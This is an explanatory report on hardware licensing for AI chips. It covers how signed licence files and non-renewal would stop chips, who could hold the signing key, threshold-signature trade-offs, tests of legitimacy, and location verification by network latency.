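# Who decides whether an AI chip user is authorized: issuers, appeals and recovery under hardware licensing

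## How a chip licence works and where someone has to decide

Hardware licensing is a proposed way of regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips it runs on. These chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built for the arithmetic that AI models need, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres. Under hardware licensing, each chip needs a current licence, a small file digitally signed by an authority, and stops working if the licence expires before a new one arrives.

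The idea of licensing chips grew out of export control. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of advanced chips, restricted their sale to China. But an export licence governs a sale, and is much less effective once the goods have left. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed to smuggling that was already under way and proposed "operating licences" for the chips themselves, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew at intervals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chip licence is a digital file that the chip reads, separate from the government's approval of a shipment. A company with a valid export licence could therefore still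 be unable to use its chips if it lacked a valid chip licence.

No country has hardware licensing for AI chips in force, though US Representative Bill Foster has planned a licensing bill. Hardware built to resist tampering is years from wide use. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still rated it as needing research, and repeated CNAS's estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and that the chips would take another four years to spread.

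### The licence file and the countdown

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) looked for the simplest licensing scheme that could work soon. A chip maker would deliver it as an update to the firmware, the low-level software a chip loads when it starts, so chips already sold could join the scheme. The scheme is usually called offline licensing because the chip checks the licence itself and needs no permanent network link.

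The licence contains a licence number, a usage allowance, a device ID that ties it to one chip, and a signature. Petrie counts the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The issuer, the body that decides whether an owner gets a licence, creates the signature with a secret number called the signing key. The chip has a matching public number, which can check a signature but cannot produce one.

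When the chip starts up, it searches its memory for a licence and runs four checks. The device ID has to match the chip. The licence number has to be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance has to be a reasonable figure (a negative number would fail). The signature has to match the issuer's public number, which is stored in the firmware. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records its number, so that it cannot be used again, and adds the allowance to an internal meter. The owner can then use the chip normally while the meter runs down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and searches for another licence. If there is none, it outputs an error message requesting one and does no further work until it arrives.

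An owner whose chips have no connection to the outside world can collect their device IDs, send them to the issuer by email or through a web form, and load the files the issuer sends back. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also mentions physical delivery.

Petrie's example licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. The paper gives no clock speed, but at an assumed 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, the sum is short:

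$$\frac{10^{15}\ \text{cycles}}{1.7\times10^{9}\ \text{cycles per second}}\approx 588{,}000\ \text{seconds}\approx 6.8\ \text{days}$$

So if the issuer turns an owner down, the chip stops within about a week.

That week is the limit only for a chip that runs without a break and has no other licence stored. Petrie would ideally let a chip store several, to spare approved owners needless interruptions, and lists no expiry date among the file's contents, so a licence already issued stays valid until the chip uses it. An owner who has just started one licence and has four more stored can run for 34 days after a refusal. Licences that an owner holds to keep chips running through a dispute or an outage are reserve licences. Petrie is wary of large stocks because they weaken the regulator's power to halt chips in an emergency, and suggests that the issuer ask for attestation (a chip's signed report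 on its own state) to show that the chip has used up its old licences before it gets new ones.

Other details also affect the figure. In the firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remained on its current licence, so an owner who has been refused a new licence and has none stored can't use the chip after a power failure. The chip also needs permanent memory to record which licences it has used, and Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each licence takes up one bit and the chip is used for five years, 100 spare bits would require each licence to last about 18 days. With ten bits, each would have to last about six months, and the regulator would have to accept that a refusal could take months to stop the chip, whatever the law said.

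A 6.8-day licence also means about 54 licences per chip per year. An operator with 10,000 chips would need more than half a million a year, or nearly 1,500 a day. Petrie expects automation to handle most of the reporting and loading, and an official at the issuer probably wouldn't review each file either. More likely, someone would decide earlier whether to add an owner to an approved list or remove them from it, and the issuer would sign licences based on that list.

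### Why switching off means not renewing

In this design, the issuer stops a chip by declining to issue its next licence, which this report calls non-renewal, rather than by sending it an order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which proposes pairing each AI chip with a guardian processor inside a sealed enclosure, gives the reason in a footnote. The owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device and could therefore block a "stop" message, but only the issuer can supply the next licence. The paper describes withholding the licence as the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

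*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the licence check from the firmware into the chip's circuits, as thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling a simple operation the chip needs. A block starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number, which goes to the issuer, probably through the owner. The issuer signs a licence for that number alone. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance and counts down as in the firmware version. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

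For the question of who decides, the move into hardware changes more than the level of security. The firmware design keeps the issuer's public number in software, which the chip maker can replace by signing an update with its own firmware key. The embedded design fixes that number in the circuit at the factory, so a chip goes on accepting the issuer chosen at its manufacture even if a later government would prefer a different one. Reserve licences also get harder. A file that fits one fresh random number is no use to an owner who wants to put it aside for later, and every restart sets the blocks back to zero, after which the owner has to reach the issuer again. (Petrie sketches other blocks that use a counter in place of the random number. Those might allow an issuer to sign ahead.)

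When a licence isn't renewed, the data centre can't tell whether the issuer refused it or simply failed to send it. The issuer may have caught a smuggler, or its server may be down, but the chip halts either way, and the error message in the firmware design reports only that there are no licences. Petrie's 2025 paper lists several possible accidents, including a broken connection to the issuer and a flaw in the security blocks themselves. The worst is the destruction of every copy of the signing key, which would disable the chips permanently. The suggested precautions are sensible: licences that last for days, backup keys in several places, and, in an emergency, licences delivered by hand on a storage device. These make accidental shutdowns rarer, but the issuer must still act for work to continue, whereas a regulator usually has to issue an order to close a running factory. If the issuer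 delays too long, the owner loses the use of the chips.

How much the owner loses without a valid licence depends on what the chip can still do. O'Gara and colleagues allow for a chip that slows down instead of stopping, and Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, a US research organisation, in which an expired chip falls to 1% of its computing performance. At that rate a one-day job would take more than three months, so for most commercial purposes this is close to a full stop. Petrie and colleagues describe a more generous "baseline ruleset" that would permit some computation whatever happened to the licence, either because it is small in scale or because somebody has already judged it safe. They compare it to a bill of rights, but concede that it would be technically very challenging because nobody could reliably correct a mistake in it afterwards.

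### The parties around the chip

A licensed chip involves six roles, and much of the confusion about authorization comes from running them together.

| Role | What it does | Who might fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | Sets the conditions for getting a licence | A legislature, a regulator or a treaty body |
| Issuer | Applies the conditions to an owner and signs the licence | Petrie leaves this open; CNAS names the manufacturer or a regulator |
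| Distributor | Delivers signed licences | Petrie suggests the chip maker, through its existing servers |
| Chip maker | Builds the chip and signs its firmware | Nvidia or AMD, for example |
| Chip owner | Applies for licences and loads them | A cloud company or an AI developer |
| Customer | Rents computing time on the owner's chips | A start-up, a university, a government office |

Some proposals merge the rule-maker with the issuer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a single central authority, which could be a national regulator or a treaty body, to define the quotas and issue the licences. This requires one fewer institution, but a chip owner who thinks the authority has misread its own quota rule can complain only to that same authority.

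CNAS would accept either the regulator or the chip maker as the source of renewals. A company that sells chips has a conflict of interest in refusing them to people, if only because refusals bring bad publicity, so Petrie would have the regulator sign the licence files and the maker only pass them along. The maker then cannot approve anybody by accident. Several bodies could also share the signing through a threshold signature, where a licence counts only if enough of them sign.

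The word "user" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the chip's owner or the owner's customer. Suppose a cloud company owns 1,000 licensed chips and rents 100 of them to a start-up that designs drugs. The issuer then learns that the start-up's main investor is on a sanctions list. It is then unclear whether the user is authorized. The cloud company bought its chips legally and has done nothing wrong. The start-up has never applied for a licence, and the licence file has a field for the chip's ID but none for whoever is renting it. If the issuer stops renewing the licences for the 100 chips, the cloud company loses the use of equipment it lawfully owns. If the issuer stops renewing them for all 1,000, every other tenant loses access too.

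CNAS gives two examples of when to withhold a licence: the chip's owner acquired it in breach of an export agreement, or its user refuses a check that the law requires. Both cases use the same off-switch, though the owner and the user may be different people. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) similarly objects that full-chip kill switches disrupt other work on the same system. In the start-up's case, the cloud company can instead suspend that one customer's account. This is a narrower remedy that providers already use widely, and Ansari counts it as a separate control. But then the cloud company decides, and the issuer has to persuade it to act or find a law that compels it to.

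### What the chip cannot settle

All four of the chip's checks concern the licence file, not the user. The chip will therefore run if the issuer mistakenly signs a licence for a smuggler, and a hospital's chips will stop if a clerk leaves it off the list. More sensors would help only to a limited extent because, as Petrie and colleagues admit, a chip cannot observe malicious intent. They give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, where the computation may be the same whether the user means to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

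The engineers know that this leaves a hole, and they leave it to others. Petrie's 2024 paper does not specify who makes licence decisions, and the 2025 paper puts the question out of scope in a footnote. O'Gara and colleagues list "How should licenses be issued?" among their open questions and call it primarily a matter of policy. In practice it breaks up into at least four decisions:

- Who qualifies for a licence? Petrie's application form could ask about the owner, the purpose and the location of the chips, but there is no standard for judging the answers.
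- What proof justifies a refusal? Petrie would let a regulator cut off chips that turn out to be missing at an inspection. Missing chips may be in a smuggler's warehouse or away for repair, and the design has no rule for how sure the regulator must be. Petrie would also let regulators hold back licences more broadly if somebody discovered very dangerous capabilities in an AI system, and in that case the owners who lose service need not have done anything.
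- Who reviews a refusal? Neither of Petrie's designs has a step for it. Petrie and colleagues would at least like authorities to be able to prove which licences they have and have not issued, and note that the second is the harder thing to prove.
- Who restores service? Technically this is trivial, since one new licence with a high enough number sets a halted chip going again. Nobody in the design has a duty to issue it, by any date.

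*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) tries to fill this gap for deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), though not for chip owners in general. In its model, the people an agent affects decide each period whether it may keep running. They pay in a special governance currency, with those who benefit paying into one side and those who are harmed paying into the other. The mechanism adds up the square roots of the payments on each side and squares the total, so many small payments count for more than one large payment of the same total. Five supporters who pay 4 each produce (5 × 2)² = 100, while a lone objector who pays 36 produces only 36, even though the supporters paid just 20 between them. If support exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent gets a signed compute licence for that period, and renewing it takes another round.

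This ingenious scheme lets people challenge the findings of harm that feed into it, which the chip designs do not. But it assumes that somebody has verified that the voters are distinct people, and that somebody else has certified a safety ceiling that no vote can raise. It also excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, for which Chandra and colleagues think a market is the wrong instrument. That is the kind of harm for which Petrie wants an off-switch.

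## Who could hold the power to sign licences

A licensed chip will run for anyone who can supply a file with the right signature, so choosing an issuer means choosing who holds the signing key. The design papers list candidates without settling on one. Petrie mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement. Petrie and colleagues describe licences that need signatures from a single government, any one government in an agreed set, a majority of the set, or all of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a national regulator or a treaty body.

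To an engineer, these arrangements are small variations on one signature check. They matter much more to the owner, because they determine who can stop the chips and who is accountable for stopping them.

### The chip maker

The chip maker already has much of what a licence issuer would need. A company such as Nvidia gives each chip its identity, keeps the public key that others use to check the chip's attestations, and runs servers that could deliver licences. It would be the obvious issuer if speed were all that mattered.

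A chip maker that issued licences would have a conflict of interest. Petrie expects refusals to bring it bad publicity, and it could also have a financial reason to approve customers. Makers might adopt licensing because it could let them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude, and a maker that issued the licences would then be vetting its own new customers. Its commercial interests could also lead it to refuse licences. It could let a customer's licences lapse during a price dispute, or after the customer ordered from a rival, and the customer would see the same error message as a smuggler. The customer might sue under the sales contract, and the maker's home government could step in, but a foreign government whose hospitals run on the chips would have little more say than any other buyer.

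Under Petrie's compromise, the maker's only role is to distribute licences that a regulator has signed. The maker could still withhold a signed licence, and the owner would know only that nothing had arrived. The regulator can easily get around this by also sending the licence directly to the owner, because the signature protects the file however it is sent.

### The firmware key

A chip maker could still influence licensing decisions without holding the licence-signing key, because in the firmware design the chip takes the regulator's public number from software that the maker signs with its firmware key.

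The chip's maker can change who issues licences through a software update. It puts the new issuer's public key into the code, gives the software a higher version number, signs it and publishes it. A chip that installs the update starts normally because the maker's signature is genuine, but from then on it rejects licences from the old regulator and accepts them from the new one. The maker could also publish a version with no licence check. It doesn't need the old regulator's agreement or signing key for either change.

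The maker can therefore override the issuer, and so can any state that can give the maker orders. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, so for most AI chips that state is the United States. Even if nine governments agreed that six of them must sign every licence, that rule would be enforced by software that one company can rewrite. A thief with the firmware key could also override the issuer, as could an employee who put a back door in the code.

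One practical limit is that somebody has to install the update. An owner who is happy with the old regulator can keep the old software and go on using that regulator's licences. This is decent protection against a maker that wants to impose a new issuer, but it doesn't stop a maker from freeing a customer's chips from the regulator's control, since the customer will gladly install that update. Petrie suggests several ways to get the licensing firmware onto chips already sold, including a legal requirement, loss of warranty, and loss of favourable treatment from BIS on future purchases. These would work just as well to push reluctant owners into accepting a change of issuer. New chips would ship with whatever version the maker had chosen.

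*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to close even this gap. Each licence sets the oldest software version that a chip may run, so the chip soon stops working if its owner declines updates. This helps repair security flaws, but it also lets whoever controls both the licences and the updates impose new terms on every owner within one licence period.

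One way to take this power away from the maker is to remove the issuer's public key from the software. Petrie's embedded design builds the key into the circuit, where no update can change it. But the maker also designs the circuit, so somebody else has to check that the finished chips contain the agreed key and no secret second one. Petrie proposes outside audits of the final design, and taking apart and imaging a sample of the chips.

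Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing roughly one device in a thousand this way. If a maker has doctored *m* chips, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^m$$

The chance of detection is 63% for 1,000 doctored chips, above 99.9% for 10,000, and under 10% for 100. Sampling would thus probably expose a maker that had altered a whole production run, but probably miss one that had secretly altered a small batch for a single customer. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that nobody could reliably buy the doctored ones. Even then, the check works only if inspectors recognise the alteration when they see it.

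If the number is fixed in the circuit, nobody can change it when the issuer loses its key or should be replaced. The alternative is to keep the number replaceable but prevent the maker from controlling updates alone. In Petrie and colleagues' 2024 interim report, the guardian processor accepts new firmware only if *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. *Toward a Global Regime* would likewise have an international or multilateral body authorise firmware updates for chips with built-in limits on computation.

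The interim report's version has a loophole, because each update can also change the list of authorised parties and the number of votes that the next update needs. With nine parties and a threshold of six, six could approve an update that removes the other three from the list. A higher threshold for membership changes would help, but if it were eight of nine, any two members could block the removal of a third that had fallen under somebody's control.

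So the official issuer's position is least secure under the scheme that could arrive soonest, the firmware update to existing chips.

### A national regulator

A regulator has advantages over a company. Parliament can give it powers by statute and take them away, it doesn't sell chips, and courts are used to hearing complaints about regulators. Petrie's application process also suits a regulator well.

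It is harder to decide which country's regulator should sign. If the chip maker's home state signs, its regulator has power over data centres in every country that buys the chips. Ansari calls this "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states will find unacceptable. A government in a trade dispute could delay renewals for the other side's companies and claim the delay was administrative. If licences lasted only a week, the effect would be quick. The affected owners would have no vote in the country that had cut them off. Buyers of US chips will also consider how the US government has handled export licences.

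If the state where the chip is located signs the licences instead, owners deal with a familiar authority under their own law. This works well for controlling dangerous training runs at home. It fails for export control, because a country that receives a smuggled chip may be glad to have it and sign its licence. The choice of regulator therefore depends on what the licence is for, but the papers often propose one licence for both purposes.

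The order in which licensing develops may determine who signs licences before anyone has debated the question. Petrie and colleagues describe a path in which security features first spread through commercial demand and US export rules, governments then require them for certain data centres, and major states set up an international body only later, perhaps after a serious AI incident. If licensing took this route, the first signing key would be a national one. Every chip made before the international body existed would need licences signed with that key, and chips with the number built into the circuit would need them for life. Petrie's embedded design would reduce this problem by using different keys for different batches of chips. This is mainly meant to limit the damage from a theft, but it would also allow a new batch to start under a new issuer.

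### Several regulators and a threshold

The usual answer to fears of one government holding this power is a threshold signature, under which a licence needs signatures from at least *k* of *n* named bodies. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from all of them, or a fraction such as two-thirds, for security, since a thief would then have to steal several keys. Most other writers want threshold signatures to prevent abuse of power, and for that purpose *k* and *n* need to be chosen with some care.

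If *r* of the *n* bodies refuse, only *n* − *r* signatures are left. The licence fails when that number is smaller than *k*, which happens as soon as

$$r \ge n-k+1$$

With nine bodies and a threshold of six, four refusals will stop the chip. If all nine must sign, one refusal is enough.

Now suppose that each body wrongly refuses an honest owner 5% of the time, and that the bodies make their mistakes independently. (The 5% is invented for the example.) A single issuer then stops an honest owner 5% of the time. If nine bodies must be unanimous, the owner needs all nine to get it right, and the chance of a wrongful stop is

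$$1-0.95^9\approx 0.37$$

or 37%. If six of nine are enough, the chip stops only when at least four bodies err at once:

$$\sum_{r=4}^{9}\binom{9}{r}(0.05)^r(0.95)^{9-r}\approx 0.00064$$

which is about 0.06%, or one case in roughly 1,600. The table adds the opposite mistake, on the assumption that each body also approves an unqualified applicant 5% of the time.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chip | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of an improper licence |
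|---|---|---|---|
| Single issuer | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 9 | 9 | 1 in 500 billion | 37% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 0.06% | 0.0001% |
| 8 of 9 | 2 | 7% | 1 in 3 billion |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 37% | 1 in 500 billion |

A high threshold protects very well against forged and improper licences, but it also makes a shutdown easier, whether accidental or deliberate. Under the six-of-nine rule, someone needs six keys to forge a licence but can stop the chips by disabling four.

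Frequent renewal magnifies the difference. If the bodies made a new decision at each of a chip's roughly 54 renewals a year, an honest owner could expect two or three wrongful stops a year with a single issuer, about 20 a year if all nine bodies had to sign, and one every 29 years or so if six of the nine did. Signing from a list of approved owners would require fewer new decisions, but a mistake on the list would last until somebody corrected it.

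Proposals for sharing this power don't always make clear whether members must agree to run a chip or to stop it. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring all or a majority of a set of governments to sign, "to ensure international accountability". Ansari describes arrangements in which several independent jurisdictions must reach consensus before anyone disables a chip. For a chip that stops when its licence isn't renewed, these rules have opposite effects. If all members must agree to run a chip, any one of them can stop it. If they must all agree to stop it, one member's signature has to be enough to keep it running, so the rule for licences becomes "any 1 of 9". Small countries that fear a foreign off-switch want the second arrangement. It protects them very well, but it also lets one lax or bribed member license anybody.

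#### When the signers aren't independent

The 0.06% figure assumes that the nine bodies judge independently. Suppose one state can tell four of them what to do because it funds them, protects them militarily or hosts their computers. Four refusals are enough to stop a chip, so if the four copy the state's decision, mistakes included, the chance of a wrongful stop returns to 5%, nearly 80 times the original figure. If the state influences only three, the chance is about 1.3%, because a wrongful stop then also requires a mistaken refusal from at least one of the other six.

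Those figures still assume that the state is trying to be fair. If it wants to shut the chips off, the 5% figure doesn't apply. A state with four votes can stop them whenever it likes, and a state with three needs only one ally.

Honest bodies can also make the same mistake, because all nine might consult the same chip registry or intelligence report. If that source wrongly marks an owner as a smuggler 5% of the time and every body relies on it, the probability of a wrongful stop is about 5% under every rule in the table. This is a reason to care more about who the signers are and what evidence they use than about whether the threshold is five or six.

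Ansari rates a related scheme, in which several parties must approve a training run before it starts, as speculative, the lowest of four grades. No prototype exists, and nobody has worked out how to manage the keys, who would choose the signatories, or how much delay the approvals would add. The scheme also needs a way to handle signatories that don't reply. Silence counts as a refusal, so a body that has lost its funding or gone on strike is counted as refusing every owner.

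Two ideas from elsewhere might help protect existing owners from deadlocks and mistaken refusals. Aarne and Petrie consider extending the life of a set of rules when its approvers disagree. A licensing group could similarly let existing owners keep running during a deadlock. The voting scheme of Chandra and colleagues for AI agents requires a higher margin of support to start an agent than to let it continue, partly so that the agent doesn't repeatedly switch on and off. A licensing group could likewise require seven signatures out of nine for an owner's first licence and four for each renewal. Stopping an existing owner would then take six refusals. If each signer independently refused by mistake 5% of the time, at least six would do so together in about one in 870,000 decisions. But an owner with four signers who always supported it could never be removed.

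Rival blocs might try to build the shared control into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, one from each bloc, that could lock down if the processors' outputs didn't match. Each bloc could then trust the device without trusting the other's processor. They think an increase in overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost would be tolerable. But this is a two-of-two threshold, so either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor misbehave. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues mention this danger of sabotage and suggest three processors that decide by a two-thirds vote.

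Aarne and Petrie also examine a cheaper arrangement, in which each bloc builds protective hardware for the other's chips. They think this could work for the sealed enclosure but advise against it for the processor, because one bloc could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and later use it to restrict the other's chips.

### A treaty body

States could create one international body and give it the signing key, instead of collecting signatures from national regulators. *Toward a Global Regime* proposes this most directly. Its central authority would approve or deny licence renewals based on current risk and on the owner's legal status and compliance with safety rules. The paper models international oversight of the chip supply chain on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear materials, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

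These models support part of the proposal by showing that rival states will sometimes accept inspection by a common body. But the IAEA inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds; it can't turn off a power station by failing to send a file. A chip-licensing body could stop chips from working that way, which none of these bodies could ever do, and it would have that power over far more users.

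Aarne and Petrie propose a more modest body. It would agree a trusted hardware design, oversee factories, keep registers of fabrication plants, chips and data centres, and decide which chips are powerful enough to need control. Each major bloc might have inspectors at the factories. The body's founding tasks don't include deciding on individual owners' applications. It could still help licensing a great deal by checking that chips contain the agreed issuer's number, which is the check needed to address the firmware key problem.

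*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that adoption limits hardware governance more than technical feasibility does. Its case that states and chip makers would adopt a shared standard rests largely on commercial interest. It says chip makers would prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones and would gain access to more markets, while governments would get a more refined tool than an embargo. It also suggests that development banks or dedicated funds pay for pilots in health systems, farm advice services and schools. These incentives are a plausible reason for chip makers to accept a common standard, but a weaker reason for a government that already controls chip exports to give that control to a committee. A health service might also be a poor place to test a chip that can stop working.

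Petrie and colleagues offer a security argument for joining, based on a simple game-theoretic model that they present as rough. In the model, an agreement among major powers lasts if others would notice cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning an AI race at or below about 75%, if states see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from uncoordinated development, and if they don't regard winning as vastly better than the existing balance of power. The model covers whether states would stay in an agreement, not whether the issuer would treat owners properly.

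States would not be equally free to leave, either. Petrie and colleagues point out that a country able to make its own chips could gradually quit by producing unlicensed ones. A country that imports all its chips would not have this option. If the body began to act unfairly, only the members with chip factories could threaten to leave, so it would have good reason to keep them happy.

A treaty body would answer to its member states. Chip owners aren't members, and international organisations usually have immunity in national courts, so an owner would depend on its government to take up the case unless the treaty let owners complain directly.

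### Misuse of the power, and the answers to it

The fullest discussion of misuse among these papers is in an appendix to the 2024 interim report. Petrie and colleagues argue there that the hardware would be of limited use to governments for controlling ordinary political activity, because it would go into powerful data-centre chips, not personal devices. They also argue that it would not let a government acting alone spy on chips, or let it interfere with them on a whim. They accept that the hardware could make mass surveillance and control more efficient, but argue that a determined government could achieve much the same without it, by allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and ordering those companies to watch their customers.

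They then suggest several protections:

- Laws, perhaps even constitutional provisions, could limit the rules that governments may load onto the chips.
- An international process could restrict the rules to matters of international security, with chips rejecting any update that lacked a quorum of signatures.
- Chips with old rules could keep running while updated chips refused to work with them. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this would give owners enough reason to update.
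- Every chip could have a permanent right to fall back on a baseline ruleset, which might limit only the size of the cluster it works in.

Outsiders may also try to abuse the system, because a security processor with extensive access to the AI chip is an attractive target for hackers. The report proposes a simple, well-tested design that anyone can inspect, updates that repair flaws, and no hidden communication. The owner could keep the chip off the internet and review any data that leaves it. The enclosure and encryption would also block some attacks that work on today's chips.

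The technical answers are reasonable, though much depends on execution. The political ones leave a gap in licensing because they mostly protect against bad rules. A government that wants to hurt one company through a rule for every chip has to hurt many others, whereas a licence can single out one owner. In their 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues class operating licences as "discretionary" and say such mechanisms can target a specific device or actor. They also concede that a comprehensive global regime "would have significant potential for abuse", and their main remedy is again to have several major states approve all the rules. That does little to protect a university when one hostile official handles its licence application.

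The baseline ruleset is the exception, since it protects an owner no matter who refuses the licence or why. The 2025 report extends the idea: authorities could sign particular AI models and simulations as safe, and any chip could then run them for ever without a licence. If they did this for most popular models, most of the chips that only run finished models might never need a licence, and the issuer would have power mainly over developers. That would greatly reduce the power that anyone could abuse. But the approvals are irrevocable, and a model's dangers may be discovered long after its release. Somebody also has to hold the power to grant approvals, and Petrie and colleagues warn that if individual states could grant them to themselves, they could undermine the international rules.

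Their report also describes how location checks could unintentionally create an issuer. Some proposals would let a chip run only if it can verify its location by exchanging messages with trusted servers at known places. Whoever runs those servers could then shut down a particular chip by not answering its messages. Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding the chip's identity from the server, or having each chip accept servers from several states. The second remedy follows the "any 1 of 9" rule, so no single state could shut down a chip by refusing to answer it.

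In a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari identifies politics as the main objection to remote disablement and rates the idea as politically speculative. Proposals to divide the authority among several jurisdictions exist, but nobody has designed one in detail. There is still confusion over whether consensus should be needed to run a chip or to stop one, which suggests that "speculative" if anything understates how undeveloped the idea is.

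### Five tests of legitimacy

A body can hold the signing key without the right to use it. Five ordinary tests for public power help determine whether it has that right. Does a law give the body this authority and set its limits? Have the people and states bound by its decisions agreed to that authority? Can an owner read the rules before applying? Is the body independent of those who gain from a refusal or an approval? Can someone else review and reverse its decisions?

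| Candidate | Legal mandate | Consent | Published rules | Independence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Only its sales contracts, unless a law delegates the task | By contract, often with few other sellers | If it chooses | Weak, since it sells the chips | A contract claim |
| National regulator | Clear at home if a statute grants it | Through elections at home, none abroad | Normal, with gaps for secret evidence | No sales to protect, but exposed to foreign policy | Courts at home, less certain for foreigners |
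| Several regulators | Needs a law in each state | Wider, but non-members have none | They must agree on one set or owners face several | Good only if no state sways several signers | Unclear which court decides |
| Treaty body | A treaty, plus national laws | From states, not directly from owners | The treaty could require it | Depends on funding and appointments | The treaty would have to create it |

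The chip maker has the weakest claim to the power to sign licences, but may have it anyway through the firmware key. A national regulator does well for owners in its own country. For owners abroad, it fails on consent and may fail on independence and review, so the same regulator could be a legitimate issuer for a data centre in Texas but not for one in Malaysia.

Any outside issuer would find it hard to obtain consent. Petrie and colleagues describe an alternative in which owners decide for themselves. Owners would commit their own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, and they couldn't undo the commitment, which others could verify. Two rival states could take turns committing a few chips, each checking that the other had followed before committing more. Both would renew before the old commitment ran out, so a failure to renew would serve as a warning. Nobody could switch off anyone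 else's chips. Because the scheme binds only owners who volunteer, it wouldn't work against smugglers.

A treaty body could do well on all five tests, but only because nobody has written the treaty yet. A designer can still give it as much independence and as generous an appeal procedure as they like, while the national regulator has to be judged with its existing faults.

The worst problem with joint signing is that refusals are hard to review. Suppose four of nine regulators refuse an owner under the six-of-nine rule. The owner has five signatures and needs one more, so it must persuade one of the four to change its mind or find a court that will order one of them to sign. Each of the four may have relied on different evidence and answer to a different legal system, and each can fairly say that its refusal alone would not have stopped the chips.

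## What can be proved about a chip and its user

Licence issuers have weaker evidence about a chip's user than about the chip itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rates ten checks that the United States could have running within about a year. The three it rates as highly effective all concern where a chip is. It rates no check on who the user is or what the user does above "medium". These ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement rather than test results, but the details of each method mostly support them.

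### Where the chip is

Location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the message over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that the maker built into it, so the landmark can tell which chip answered, and the landmark times the round trip. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip no farther away than

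$$d_{\max}=\frac{200\,t}{2}=100\,t\ \text{km}$$

Suppose an owner says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and one of them responds to a landmark server in that city in 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km of the landmark. That area includes Singapore and much of Sumatra but no part of China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 1,900 km away, and a signal would take about 19 milliseconds to get there and back.

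The formula gives only a maximum distance. Routers, detours and busy servers all add delay, and each extra millisecond widens the circle by 100 km. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip, or at least its key, is close by, while a slow reply proves very little. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur may be in Shenzhen, or it may be near the server but on a bad connection. So the method is much better at confirming that an honest owner's chip is where it should be than at proving that a chip was smuggled. To prove smuggling, an issuer would want a fast reply to a landmark near the forbidden place, but a smuggler has every reason to keep the chip from answering at all. If the chip did answer a Hong Kong server in one millisecond, it would have to be within 100 km of Hong Kong and couldn't be in Malaysia.

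*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical outline, describes how to get tighter estimates. The landmarks first ping one another (send a short message and time the reply) across known distances. The system uses the results to fit a curve that converts a delay into a likely maximum distance, with about 95% of the observations under it. Each landmark then pings the chip perhaps 20 times and keeps the fastest reply, which gives a circle around the landmark that likely contains the chip. The system combines the circles from several landmarks into one region. The outline cites research that achieved a median error under 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States with 450.

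That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China. The margin is smaller for Taiwan, because Taipei is only about 250 km from the Chinese city of Fuzhou. Half of all errors are larger than the median. The 95% curve gives a smaller circle than physical limits alone would, but with less certainty. About one observation in 20 falls outside the curve, so a lawful chip with a similarly unusual connection could appear to be somewhere it isn't.

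Those figures come from research on locating internet servers, and there is less evidence from AI chips themselves. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, with landmarks on Google's ordinary cloud service, and Avellar and Grunewald describe a "rudimentary" prototype on the same chip. Neither gives an error rate. An H100 can evidently take part in the exchange, but it is still unknown how often the result would be wrong across thousands of them in real data centres.

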